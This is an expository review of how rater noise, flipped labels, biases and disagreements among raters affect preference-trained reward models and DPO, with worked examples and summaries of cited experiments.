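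Im and Li tested the prediction on Anthropic's persona datasets, which contain statements that do or don't fit a given trait. Accuracy held up under higher flip rates for a trait whose statements the model's vectors separated clearly than for the desire to remove safety precautions, whose statements they separated poorly. The models ranked in the same order on withstanding flips as on separating the statements, with an instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B best and a 3-billion-parameter model worst.

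These results support the view that rater noise damages reward models, but mainly for comparisons that are hard to judge. Such comparisons are common in preference data because developers often pair two responses from the same model, and even researchers find these pairs hard to rank.

Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, also connect clear preferences with better results. They study regret, the true reward lost by choosing the response that the learned model ranks first rather than the one that is actually best. A parameter α describes how clear the preferences are. At α = 0 any number of comparisons can be close to coin flips, and as α approaches 1 the best response nearly always wins by a clear margin. If the learned rewards have a squared error of e, regret is at most of order

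$$e^{1/(3-2\alpha)}$$

If e = 0.001 and we ignore constants, that is 0.1 at α = 0 and about 0.03 at α = 0.5, and it approaches 0.001 as α approaches 1.

Luo and colleagues also ran a simulation with 16,384 training comparisons and a small neural network. For between 10% and 80% of the pairs, they replaced the probability that one response wins with a random value between 0.4 and 0.6. Regret rose and varied more as they changed more pairs. They take this as evidence that developers may need to filter out ambiguous pairs. But they left the true rewards unchanged, so the labels for these pairs became nearly random even though the responses were no closer in quality. This is equivalent to a uniform flip rate of up to 40% across the dataset. The simulation therefore shows the harm from careless labels better than the harm from real ambiguity, where choosing the wrong response loses little reward.

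### Whether injected flips resemble real errors

Most of this evidence comes from labels that researchers corrupted on purpose, and critics can object that real rater noise is different. Researchers often reverse the labels on a fixed share of pairs chosen at random, which *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) calls a "standard protocol", but real mistakes are more likely on some pairs than on others. The clean labels also often come from a neural network, and another network may learn them more easily than human judgments.

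When the starting labels come from people, they are already noisy. Wu swapped between 0% and 50% of the labels in HH-RLHF. If a quarter of those labels were already wrong, swapping 10% of all labels at random would raise the share that are wrong only to 30%, because some swaps correct an error. The multiplier for the added noise is still 1/(1 − 2 × 0.1)², or about 1.6, whatever the starting error rate. But the experiment can't show how much better the reward model would be without the original errors.

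The damage can also be modest when data is plentiful. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained with half its labels made arbitrary scored 75.7% on RewardBench, a common test of reward models, compared with 84.3% without added noise. Arbitrary labels are right about half the time, so roughly 25% of all labels were flipped. A fourfold loss of effective data may lower quality only slightly. If the highest achievable gold reward grows as the square root of log M, as Aouad and colleagues found, cutting 100,000 comparisons to the equivalent of 25,000 lowers it by only about 6%.

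Researchers who consider noise harmful have tried to answer the objection by starting with cleaner data. Im and Li put the existing noise in HH-RLHF at 25–30%, so they chose the persona datasets instead. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* uses datasets in which an automatic check flagged only 1–6% of labels, compared with 39% in HH-RLHF. The researchers flipped some labels in one of these datasets, trained one reward model in the ordinary way and another that ignored suspicious labels, and used each to train Qwen2.5-7B. Ignoring suspicious labels raised the language model's safety score from 0.727 to 0.745 on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and from 0.217 to 0.268 on another benchmark, FFT. These gains show how much the filter recovered, but measuring the total damage from the noise would require a comparison with a reward model trained on the unflipped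 labels.

They also reply that realistic errors may do more harm than uniform flips, because mistakes tied to content don't average out. Xu and colleagues tested this by flipping the pairs that a simulated noise model, based on features such as length, rated most likely to be mislabeled. On HH Golden, a dataset where the preferred and rejected responses differ greatly, flipping 10% of the pairs cut a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate from 87% to 34%, while its accuracy at recognizing the better response fell only from 98.9% to 93.5%. On another dataset, UltraFeedback, the win rate fell from 67% to 56% when they flipped 20% of the pairs but was back at 64% when they flipped 40%, even though accuracy had dropped almost to chance. The 53-point drop on HH Golden is weak evidence of how much harm such errors usually do, because the win rates are so erratic.

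## The case that rater noise regularizes and informs

Rater noise could help a reward model in two ways. Contradictory labels may regularize the model by keeping it from fitting its training data too confidently. They may also inform it about how close two responses are in quality, because people contradict each other and themselves more often when the responses are close. Any wrong label, even a misplaced click, limits the model's confidence, but wrong labels carry information only if they are more common on some pairs than on others.

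### How flips limit the margin

Let m be the margin in favor of the better response. If every label is correct, the logistic loss on the pair is ℓ(m) = log(1 + e^(−m)), which keeps falling as m grows. If raters flip a share ε of the labels, the average loss is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-m) = \ell(m) + \varepsilon m$$

because ℓ(−m) is larger than ℓ(m) by exactly m. Flips therefore act like a charge of ε on every unit of margin. The clean loss falls quickly at small margins and slowly at large ones, so beyond a certain point a larger margin costs more than it saves. That point is log((1 − ε)/ε).

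| Flip rate | Best margin | Predicted probability at that margin |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9 | 95% |
| 10% | 2.2 | 90% |
| 25% | 1.1 | 75% |
| 40% | 0.4 | 60% |

These margins apply to pairs on which error-free raters would always agree. On closer pairs the best margin is smaller still.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) show in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* what can go wrong without such a limit. If raters always prefer response A to response B, the Bradley-Terry margin between the two is infinite. The policy that maximizes reward minus the KL penalty for drifting from the original model then never produces B, however large the penalty's weight β. This can also happen by chance in a small sample. If raters prefer A 80% of the time, three of them will all choose A about half the time, and the data will then contain no votes for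 B.

Flips make the margin finite, so the penalty has some effect again. With 10% flips, the best policy raises the odds of A over B by a factor of 9 at β = 1. But at β = 0.1 the factor is 9 to the power of 10, or about 3.5 billion, so the policy still almost never produces B.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues consider DPO more exposed to this problem than RLHF with a separate reward model. Developers usually underfit reward models by regularizing them, which keeps the margins finite, but DPO has no reward model to underfit. Their remedy, IPO, limits the reward without relying on noise. It replaces the Bradley-Terry reward with the probability that a response beats a randomly drawn alternative, which can't exceed 1. Suppose responses A and B are equally common in the data and A always wins. If a response's match against itself counts as half a win, A scores 0.75 and B scores 0.25. A model that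 was equally likely to produce either will now produce A 62% of the time at β = 1 and 99% of the time at β = 0.1. With the Bradley-Terry reward, it would produce A 100% of the time in both cases. Theorists still work with IPO, and *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) presents results for it first and for DPO in an appendix.

The idea that noise can act as a penalty long predates RLHF. In *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (1995), Bishop showed that adding noise to a neural network's inputs is equivalent to adding a term to its error function. That term penalizes steep changes in the output as the input varies, which favors smoother functions. The result concerns noisy inputs, not noisy labels. Bishop also points out that minimizing the penalized error directly is a practical alternative to training with noise. In a technical report from the same year, *Regularization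 and Complexity Control in Feed-forward Networks*, he recommends explicit regularization over training with noise for most practical applications.

The case for an explicit penalty is even stronger with flipped labels. An ordinary penalty on the size of the margin pulls it only toward zero, while the term εm that flips add to the average loss keeps pulling it past zero, toward ranking the pair wrongly. A penalty also loses no information from the data, whereas at a 25% flip rate four labels carry only as much information as one clean label. Label smoothing gives the same average loss as flips without making any label wrong.

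Flipped labels limit the margin only if the network averages over them. When each pair has one label, no pair shows disagreement, so the network can only average across similar pairs, by treating them alike. A network that memorizes individual labels instead can become as confident about the wrong ones as about the right ones.

### What inconsistent choices reveal

A perfectly consistent rater reveals only which response is better. Suppose responses A, B and C have rewards of 0, 0.5 and 3.5. A consistent rater always ranks C above B and B above A, and would do the same if B's reward were 3. A Bradley-Terry rater would choose differently in the two cases:

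| Choice | If B's reward is 0.5 | If B's reward is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| B over A | 62% | 95% |
| C over B | 95% | 62% |
| C over A | 97% | 97% |

The difference matters when a language model has to choose between a risky answer and a safe one. If a risky answer turns out like C half the time and like A the other half, its average reward is 1.75. That is better than a safe answer like B if B's reward is 0.5, but worse if B's reward is 3. Training on many prompts involves similar trade-offs, because a change that improves some answers can make others worse.

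Learning the strength of a preference takes many labels, particularly when the margin is large. Estimating a margin with a standard error of 0.25 takes about 70 labels if the true margin is 0.5 and about 350 if it is 3, because nearly all the labels agree when the margin is that large.

Real raters only partly match this description. In the repeat test from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people confirmed their strong preferences more often than their slight ones. But many of the split votes that Zhang and colleagues examined came from differences in taste rather than from responses of nearly equal quality.

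Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) prove in *Human irrationality* that, in some choices between two actions, noisy behavior reveals everything about the rewards a person is pursuing, while perfectly rational behavior reveals nothing. A rational person always takes the better action, so if the same action is better under every reward function an observer is considering, the choice rules none of them out. A noisy person takes the better action more often when the gap in reward is larger. The proof assumes the observer knows the exact probability of each action, which in practice would require many repeated choices.

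They also simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, in random decision problems with 10 states and 64 possible reward functions. With enough data, and at some level of severity, an observer who modeled the irrationality correctly learned more from seven of the eight kinds than from rational behavior. In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so the observer learned almost nothing. A driver who planned three steps ahead sometimes went off the road to overtake, and the observer learned about as much from this as from ruling out two of the four functions. Short-sightedness is a bias rather than noise, though, so the results for noisy choices are more relevant to Bradley-Terry raters.

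### When the model of the rater is wrong

These benefits depend on knowing how people err. When the observer in the simulations treated biased people as merely noisy, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored their behavior and kept its initial beliefs. For example, a short-sighted person may walk toward a nearby reward because they haven't noticed a larger one farther away, and the observer then concludes that the distant reward can't be much larger. Chan and colleagues found that in many cases, knowing the type of bias but not its strength was enough for the observer to do much better than it did by assuming noise.

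Reward models face the same risk. The Bradley-Terry formula converts a win rate of 75% into a margin of 1.1. That margin is correct if raters found the two responses fairly close, but much too low if one response is far better and a quarter of the labels were flipped at random.

The formula also assumes a certain level of rater reliability. A more general version gives the better response a probability of σ(b × margin), where a higher b means a more reliable rater. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) note in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that researchers often leave b at 1 or set it by rule of thumb. In their simulated navigation tasks, overestimating b did more harm than underestimating it. If a rater picks a response that is worse by 2, the formula gives that choice a probability of 12% at b = 1 but only 0.005% at b = 5, so at b = 5 a single mistake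 almost rules out the true rewards. Estimating b from 20 answers about known rewards improved the results, even for people with systematic biases.

A neural reward model can make up for a wrong value of b, the assumed reliability of raters, by scaling all its scores up or down. Inconsistent labels therefore show how large the gap in reward between two responses is relative to other gaps, but not its absolute size. If raters differ in reliability, no single scale is right for all of them.

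*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) supports a more basic objection. It studies preferences between short segments of behavior, such as a few moves in a grid world. The standard model assumes that people compare the total reward within each segment. Knox and colleagues prove that if the preferences contain no noise, this model isn't guaranteed to recover a reward function that leads to the right behavior, even with unlimited data. They propose that people instead compare how far each segment falls short of the best possible decisions. Such preferences do identify a suitable reward function, and this model also predicted people's actual choices better. This suggests that the standard model depends on raters making mistakes at the rates it assumes because it leaves out something that people take into account.

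However, the alternative doesn't help with ordinary chat data. Knox and colleagues note that the two models coincide when both segments start in the same state, run to the end and involve no randomness. Two complete responses to the same prompt meet these conditions.

Raters may also become more reliable with practice. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) analyze how to infer the rewards of a person who is still learning to act well. For each of two models of this learning, they either prove guarantees for methods of inferring the rewards or show that such guarantees are impossible.

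### Reversing 30% of the labels

Shen and colleagues tested the effect of flips on reward models in 2024, using language models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters that are now old. They trained on four public datasets: HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, SafeRLHF and a set of votes from the LMSYS chatbot arena. They then reversed 30% of the training labels at random and measured how much of its best accuracy each model kept:

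| Base model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | LMSYS | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million | 88.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 84.9% |
| Llama 2 chat, 7 billion | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 90.7% |

Shen and colleagues conclude that flipping preference labels has little effect until 30–40% of them are flipped. But they measure the share of its original accuracy that a model keeps, which makes the losses look small because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. If the plain Llama 2 model scored 70% on HH-RLHF before the flips, keeping 78.9% of that would leave it at about 55%.

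Redundant data probably explains much of the resilience. A dataset with 30% of its labels flipped is about as informative as a clean dataset 16% of its size. According to Shen and colleagues, reward models need at least half of SafeRLHF's pairs to reach 95% of their full accuracy, but only 10–25% of the pairs in datasets such as HH-RLHF. As this comparison predicts, every model trained on SafeRLHF with flipped labels lost more than 5% of its accuracy. But so did every model trained on HH-RLHF, where more of the data should have been redundant.

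The flips changed the models' confidence more than their rankings. As the flip rate rose, the predicted probabilities moved toward 0.5, mostly without crossing it, so the calibration error could fall by more than half while accuracy changed little. That drop occurred in models trained on UltraFeedback and tested on RewardBench. Language models wrote and ranked UltraFeedback's responses, so the result shows the effect of deliberate flips on AI labels, not of human inconsistency.

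### Whether rescaling would do the same

Shen and colleagues didn't compare the flips with the simpler option of training on the original labels and shrinking the scores afterwards. There is good reason to expect a similar result, because random flips contain no information about the responses, so any improvement in calibration has to come from lower confidence. With unlimited data, flipping 30% of the labels turns a win probability of p into 0.3 + 0.4p. This doesn't change which response is more likely to win, and a developer could apply the formula to a finished model without flipping any labels.

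Temperature scaling is simpler still, dividing every margin by a single number that developers choose by checking predictions on held-out data. Flips shrink large margins by a larger factor than small ones.

Dividing every score by the same number doesn't change which response best-of-n picks, and in reinforcement learning, halving the scores leads to the same policy as doubling the KL coefficient β. If flips only rescaled the scores, developers could get the same benefit from a stronger KL penalty. Any further benefit would have to come from flips shrinking the scores unevenly, which could, for instance, make the reward model harder to exploit.

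### Every vote or only the majority

Real disagreement could be more useful than random flips because it varies from pair to pair. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) analyzes what developers lose when they replace individual labels with a majority vote. In its basic model, m people label each of n items. They all judge by the same underlying scores, and their chance of making a mistake is a logistic function of those scores.

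When m raters label each of n pairs, a model trained on every label learns scores on the right scale, and the variance of its errors shrinks in proportion to 1/(nm). Training on majority votes inflates the scores by a factor that grows as √m, and the variance shrinks only in proportion to 1/(n√m). For example, if the true margin is 1, a single rater picks the better response 73% of the time and a majority of nine picks it 93% of the time, so a model fit to the majority votes learns a margin of about 2.7. The majority vote also discards information, because its outcome is almost certain on all but the closest pairs.

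The advantage of training on every label can reverse if people make mistakes at rates that differ from those built into the model. As the number of labels per item grows, a model trained on every label then eventually stops improving, while one trained on majority votes continues to improve. Using majority votes also loses little when the labels for most items are close to coin flips. In experiments on two real datasets and one partly synthetic one, Cheng and colleagues found that training on every label gave better calibration and fewer errors. However, their theory doesn't cover differences in taste, because it assumes that everyone judges by the same scores.

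Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches on reward models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using 500 held-out pairs from each of their datasets. The table shows the average probability that the models gave to the response they favored:

| Test pairs | Trained on majority labels | Trained on every vote |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, raters agreed | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| MultiPref, most raters saw a tie | 0.66 | 0.58 |
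| HelpSteer2, raters agreed | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| HelpSteer2, most raters saw a tie | 0.67 | 0.63 |

On MultiPref, these probabilities correspond to margins of roughly 1.3 on agreed pairs and 0.7 on ties for the majority-trained model, and 0.7 and 0.3 for the model trained on every vote. Training on every vote thus cut both margins by about half, so dividing the majority-trained model's scores by 2 would have had almost the same effect.

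Even after training on every vote, the models gave contested pairs margins similar to those of pairs on which raters agreed. If they had learned from the disagreement, their margins would have shrunk mainly on contested pairs. Zhang and colleagues also trained a model to predict the combined HelpSteer2 ratings directly. The average gap between its predicted ratings for two responses was 1.57 where raters agreed, 1.34 where they strongly favored opposite responses, and 0.86 where most saw a tie.

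The Bradley-Terry formula allows a margin near zero on a contested pair, but the network has to predict the disagreement from the text alone. A single score per response may make this difficult. When Zhang and colleagues used every vote to train models that predict a range of rewards for each response, the models were better at telling contested pairs from agreed ones, by 0.16 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Individual votes therefore contain useful information, but a standard reward model doesn't extract much of it.

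Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, measured how much rater disagreement adds to simple rescaling. Their models graded the severity of bullying comments on Instagram, so the results may not carry over to reward models. Five people had labeled each comment, and they all chose the same severity for only 4.1% of the comments. The researchers started with a model trained on majority labels and checked how closely its probabilities matched the split of votes. They then compared several corrections by how much of the gap to the best achievable score each one closed:

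| Method | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Temperature scaling, using majority labels | 50% |
| More flexible correction, using majority labels | 58% |
| Flexible correction, using the split of votes | 67% |
| Retraining on the split of votes, then correcting | 70% |

Most of the improvement came from reducing the model's overconfidence, which didn't require any information about disagreement. On two other datasets, temperature scaling closed 63% and 27% of the gap, and a correction based on the votes was no better. Where the votes did help, fitting the correction with one vote per comment worked almost as well as with five, because the correction has only 12 parameters and draws on all the comments together.

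A reward model that reproduces the split of rater votes may suit questions of taste, but it will be too unsure when one response is simply wrong. If ten people judge independently, each is right 70% of the time, and seven choose response A over response B, the probability that A is better is about 97%, not 70%. Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026), in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, compared vote shares with the correct answers in 39 datasets labeled by people. On average, an answer's vote share understated how likely it was to be correct. Temperature scaling reduced the average calibration error of the vote shares only from 12.0% to 10.6%.

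## The case that the pattern of errors matters more than their number

Two datasets with the same number of wrong labels can teach a reward model different rankings. Suppose response C is better than B, B is better than A, and raters who made no errors would always prefer the better response. In one dataset, raters err 30% of the time on every pair. In the other, they err 5% of the time on B against A, 40% on C against A, and 45% on C against B, which also averages 30%.

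| Response | Average win rate, even errors | Average win rate, uneven errors |
|---|---|---|
| C | 70% | 57.5% |
| B | 50% | 70% |
| A | 30% | 22.5% |

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that if raters compare all pairs equally often, a Bradley-Terry model with unlimited data ranks responses by their average win rate against the others. Voting theorists call this rule the Borda count. The reward model ranks C first when errors are even but B first when they are uneven, although C still wins most of its comparisons with both A and B in the uneven case.

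### Errors that keep the order

If every preference label is equally likely to be flipped, each win rate's distance from 50% shrinks by the same factor. The ranking therefore stays the same at any flip rate below one half, as long as raters compare all pairs equally often.

Choosing the better response in a single pair requires weaker assumptions about the errors. In *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) studied yes-or-no labels whose flip rate can vary with the content in any way, as long as it stays below one half. They proved that a method that learns to predict the noisy labels as well as possible also learns to predict the clean ones as well as possible. Its excess error on clean labels is at most 1/(1 − 2ρ) times its excess error on noisy ones, where ρ is the highest flip rate. At ρ = 45%, this factor is 10. The flip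 rates in the uneven dataset above stay below one half, so a classifier that read two responses together could still choose correctly every time. A reward model, however, has to give each response a single score, and no three scores reproduce that dataset's win rates.

Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, analyzes which errors matter when an agent learns directly from comparisons, without a reward model. If the true difference between two outcomes is Δ, and the flip rate q depends only on the size of that difference, the average label is

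$$\mathrm{sign}(\Delta)\,\bigl(1 - 2q(|\Delta|)\bigr)$$

If raters err 25% of the time on every pair, each comparison counts for half its full value. If they instead err 45% of the time on close pairs and 2% on clear ones, close pairs count for 10% and clear ones for 96%. The agent then keeps nearly all the information about large differences, where a wrong choice would do the most harm.

Yu also considers position bias, a tendency to choose whichever option comes first. Suppose attentive raters would choose response A over B 40% of the time, but half of all choices go to the first response regardless of content. A then wins 70% of the time if it always comes first and 20% if it always comes second. With random ordering, A wins 45% of the time on average, so B correctly comes out ahead. The bias depends only on the order of presentation, so random ordering makes it favor each response equally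 often.

Yu concludes that position bias leaves the expected update unchanged, but with the bias defined this way, the update should shrink while keeping its direction, because only half of the choices reflect the content. Random ordering turns the position bias into a uniform flip rate of 25% for any single pair.

### When the scores don't fit

Strength-dependent noise fits the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, but uniform flips produce margins that don't add up, so the scores depend on which pairs raters compare. Suppose responses A, B and C have rewards of 0, 2 and 4, and uniform flips reverse 25% of Bradley-Terry raters' choices. The records then imply a margin of 0.80 for each gap of 2 but only 1.05 for the gap of 4. With unlimited data, the reward model learns these scores:

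| Pairs compared | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three equally often | 0 | 0.63 | 1.26 |
| A with B, B with C | 0 | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| A with B, A with C | 0 | 0.80 | 1.05 |
| A with C, B with C | 0 | 0.25 | 1.05 |

These differences can change behavior. A risky answer that turns out like A half the time and like C the other half has a true average reward of 2, the same as B. Its learned reward averages about 0.53 with both the third and fourth sets of comparisons, but it loses to B with the third and beats B with the fourth.

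Unbalanced comparisons can also reverse the ranking. If raters compare a response D, with a reward of 5, only with A, D scores 1.08, below C's 1.60 in the second row of the table. At this flip rate, a response compared only with much worse ones can't score more than about 1.1 above them, however good it is. The best responses are therefore the most likely to score too low, unless raters also compare them with other good ones.

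By contrast, Han, Luo and Xu (2026) prove in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* that when noise is strength-dependent and the formula holds, the estimated scores approach the true ones under a wide range of comparison designs. The choice of pairs then affects the scores' precision, but not the values they approach.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model is good enough if it ranks responses correctly, whatever the distances between their scores. That is true for best-of-n, but the distances affect the result of reinforcement learning, which averages scores over many responses. The example with D also shows that errors can sometimes change the order.

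Christiano and colleagues built a 10% chance of a random answer into their formula, which addresses this misfit. To match a uniform 25% rate of flipped answers, the chance would have to be 50%, since half of random answers are right. Knox and colleagues estimated this chance from the data in one version of their models and pointed out that Christiano and colleagues hadn't explained why they chose 10%.

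### A length bias that survives more data

Suppose every pair contains a long response and a short one, and the better response's reward is higher by 0.5. The long response is better in half of the pairs. Unbiased Bradley-Terry raters choose the worse response 38% of the time.

Now suppose that all raters like length, and judge the longer response as if its reward were 1 higher. They err 18% of the time when the longer response is better and 62% of the time when the shorter one is, so the overall error rate rises only from 38% to 40%. But a reward model trained on enough unbiased choices would rank all the pairs correctly, while one trained on the biased choices would get half of them wrong.

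When raters share a bias, extra labels make the mistake more certain. If the short response is better, a single biased rater chooses it 38% of the time, but a majority of 101 such raters chooses it only about 0.6% of the time. With more labels, the reward model approaches a margin of 0.5 in favor of the wrong response.

Ordinary tests won't reveal the problem if the same raters label the test data. The model will predict that the long response wins 62% of these pairs, and the raters will choose it in 62% of them, so the model will be perfectly calibrated to the labels but wrong about quality.

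Theory suggests that no training method can fix this in general. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, consider errors whose probability depends on both the content and the true label, as it does here. They prove that, in the worst case, a method trained only on noisy labels cannot avoid an error proportional to the average noise rate, and that ordinary training already achieves the best possible guarantee. Doing better takes some clean labels or strong assumptions about the data. A developer could assume that raters favor length, for example, but only after noticing that bias.

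### Raters who want different things

A similar problem arises even when nobody makes a mistake. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as who the rater is. Their main example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid program for low-income students. If 80% of users lose 1 unit of reward from the information and 20% gain 20, including it raises the average reward by 3.2. But 80% of the votes go against it, so the reward model learns to give higher scores to responses that leave it out.

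A response's Borda count depends mostly on how often it wins, and little on how much it wins by. *AnyRank* (2026) gives an example from outside preference data, in which one policy scores 1 in 70% of trials and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.7, while another averages 0.85. The first wins about 70% of their comparisons, so Bradley-Terry ranks it higher despite its lower average, and the statistical confidence in that ranking grows with more data.

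Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that pooling can be harmless. If the differences between raters are independent from response to response and have the same distribution for each, then under mild conditions the reward model ranks responses by their average reward. A rater's taste for one kind of response violates the independence condition, because it affects all responses of that kind in the same way.

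Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with summaries. One third of raters strongly prefer long summaries, one third strongly prefer short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones:

| Raters | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Like short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Like medium summaries | 0 | 1 | 0 |

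Medium summaries come first under the Borda count even though they have the lowest average reward, 1 against 1.33 for the others. If each rater is perfectly consistent, a medium summary beats either alternative 67% of the time. If raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, it wins only 50.3% of the time, because raters with a slight preference often choose against it, while those with a strong preference rarely do. Rater noise therefore removes most, though not quite all, of the distortion.

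Pooled rankings also depend on which responses the developer includes. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, one group gives three responses rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and an equally large group gives them 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average, at 5, and ranks first when the third makes up 2% of the sampled alternatives. When that share rises to 4%, the first response overtakes the second. The first beats the third 57% of the time and the second beats it only 52%, so each extra comparison with the third helps the first response more than the second. The example assumes unlimited data. The analysis covers DPO, but Shirali and colleagues expect the same of RLHF with a reward model.

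In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues tested pooling on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which raters judged some pairs of responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The researchers trained reward models on each part separately and on both together, then evaluated them on pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

| Training data | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
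|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmless | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model preferred the harmful response in a quarter of cases, even though its training labels included explicit judgments of harm. Predicting a range of rewards for each response, and scoring it by the low end of that range, reduced this to 13.4% but lowered accuracy by 2 points.

Shirali and colleagues later proved that no method can reliably learn the ranking by average reward from anonymous comparisons. Knowing only which pairs of labels come from the same person is enough for a partial correction. Most teams that collect preference data could easily record this, whereas the clean labels needed to correct a length bias that raters share are harder to get.

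### Tests with structured errors

Yu compared kinds of error at the same flip rate, about 25%, on a simulated task of landing a spacecraft. The table shows the final scores of a basic method and of a version that adds a second network, which learns from the same comparisons how promising each situation is:

| Errors | Basic method | With second network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 262 | 258 |
| Uniform flips | 70 | 259 |
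| Near ties | 258 | 261 |
| Position bias | 250 | 263 |

The results with the basic method support the claim that the pattern of errors matters more than their number. But with the second network, the pattern made no difference, so the harm from uniform flips depended as much on the method as on the labels. The theory also predicts that position bias should weaken the signal about as much as uniform flips do, so it doesn't fully explain the result for position bias.

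Errors near ties can do harm. When Yu used a language model as the judge, it was right only 53% of the time on pairs of crashes with nearly equal outcomes. Early in training almost every attempt ended in a crash, so most of the comparisons the agent learned from were of this kind. The agent eventually landed in 27% of attempts, compared with 92% with error-free comparisons. Reward models may have the same problem if most of their training pairs contain two similar responses.

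Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) ran a broader test on simulated robots in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained reward models on comparisons of short stretches of movement and made the errors depend on features such as how similar the movements were or how much force they involved. They tried eight kinds of structured error at flip rates of 10% to 40%. Structured errors led to a lower final score than uniform flips at the same rate in 30 of 32 cases for a running task called HalfCheetah, 24 of 32 for a four-legged walker, and 11 of 32 for a two-legged one. Scores varied widely between runs, and each case had only five runs, so the difference between tasks is clearer than most of the individual results.

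One of the most damaging patterns in HalfCheetah was flipping labels on close pairs. With 30% of all labels flipped, the robot scored 182 under this pattern, against 473 under uniform flips. This seems to contradict Yu, but Li and colleagues reversed every label on the pairs the reward model was least certain about. That 100% flip rate is far above the one-half limit, whereas a rater who can't tell two responses apart errs about half the time.

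Li and colleagues also had an AI model act as the rater by comparing images. In a pole-balancing task, the model was wrong 46% of the time, mostly on nearly identical images, and the agent scored −201, compared with −2,237 under uniform flips at the same rate. With a larger model that was wrong 7% of the time, the agent did worse than under uniform flips at that rate, scoring −158 against −22. The researchers ran the larger models only once each, so the first result is striking but doesn't establish a rule.

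In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) ran the test closest to ordinary preference data. They trained Pythia-2.8B, a small, older language model, on HH-RLHF with labels flipped either at random or by length, so that shorter responses seemed better. They then measured how often the trained model favored the response people had preferred. Dr.DPO is a variant of DPO designed to withstand noisy labels.

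| Flip rate | DPO, random | DPO, by length | Dr.DPO, random | Dr.DPO, by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.2% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 51.7% | 65.4% | 62.1% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 54.3% | 64.2% | 49.2% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 54.3% | 62.7% | 48.3% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 52.0% | 58.8% | 44.9% |

At a flip rate of 20%, random flips lowered DPO's score by less than half a point, while length-dependent flips lowered it by 9 points. Dr.DPO's score fell by 2 points with random flips and 17 with length-dependent flips, and the larger drop left it below plain DPO and slightly below chance. A likely reason is that methods of this kind give less weight to labels to which the model assigns low probability. Once the model has learned to prefer shorter responses, these are the correct labels that favor longer ones. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* also warns that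 many denoising methods assume the same error rate everywhere.

DPO's results are erratic (it did worse at a flip rate of 10% than at 20%), so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. Cho and colleagues' method, which gives less weight to pairs whose margin is fragile, fell from 66.8% to 58.3% at a flip rate of 20%. At 40% it was level with plain DPO.

Li and colleagues report a similar weakness in RIME, which filters and corrects suspicious labels. Compared with three other methods, RIME failed to come first in 94% of cases on HalfCheetah, 63% on the two-legged walker and 56% on the four-legged one. A method as good as the other three would miss first place 75% of the time, so only the HalfCheetah result counts clearly against RIME.

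### Making shared errors independent

Developers who accept all this can still reply that they control how they collect the data. If they use many raters with different biases, a shared error can become something closer to random noise. In a derivation by Sun and colleagues, no rater chooses at random. Each adds a personal bias to the true reward of each response and picks the response with the higher total. If the biases are independent across raters and responses, and follow a particular bell-like distribution, the pooled choices match the Bradley-Terry formula exactly.

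In the length example, suppose half the raters add 1 to the longer response and half add 1 to the shorter one. A short response that is better by 0.5 now wins 60% of the time, close to the 62% it would win with unbiased raters. Each rater is as biased as before, but more of the labels are correct.

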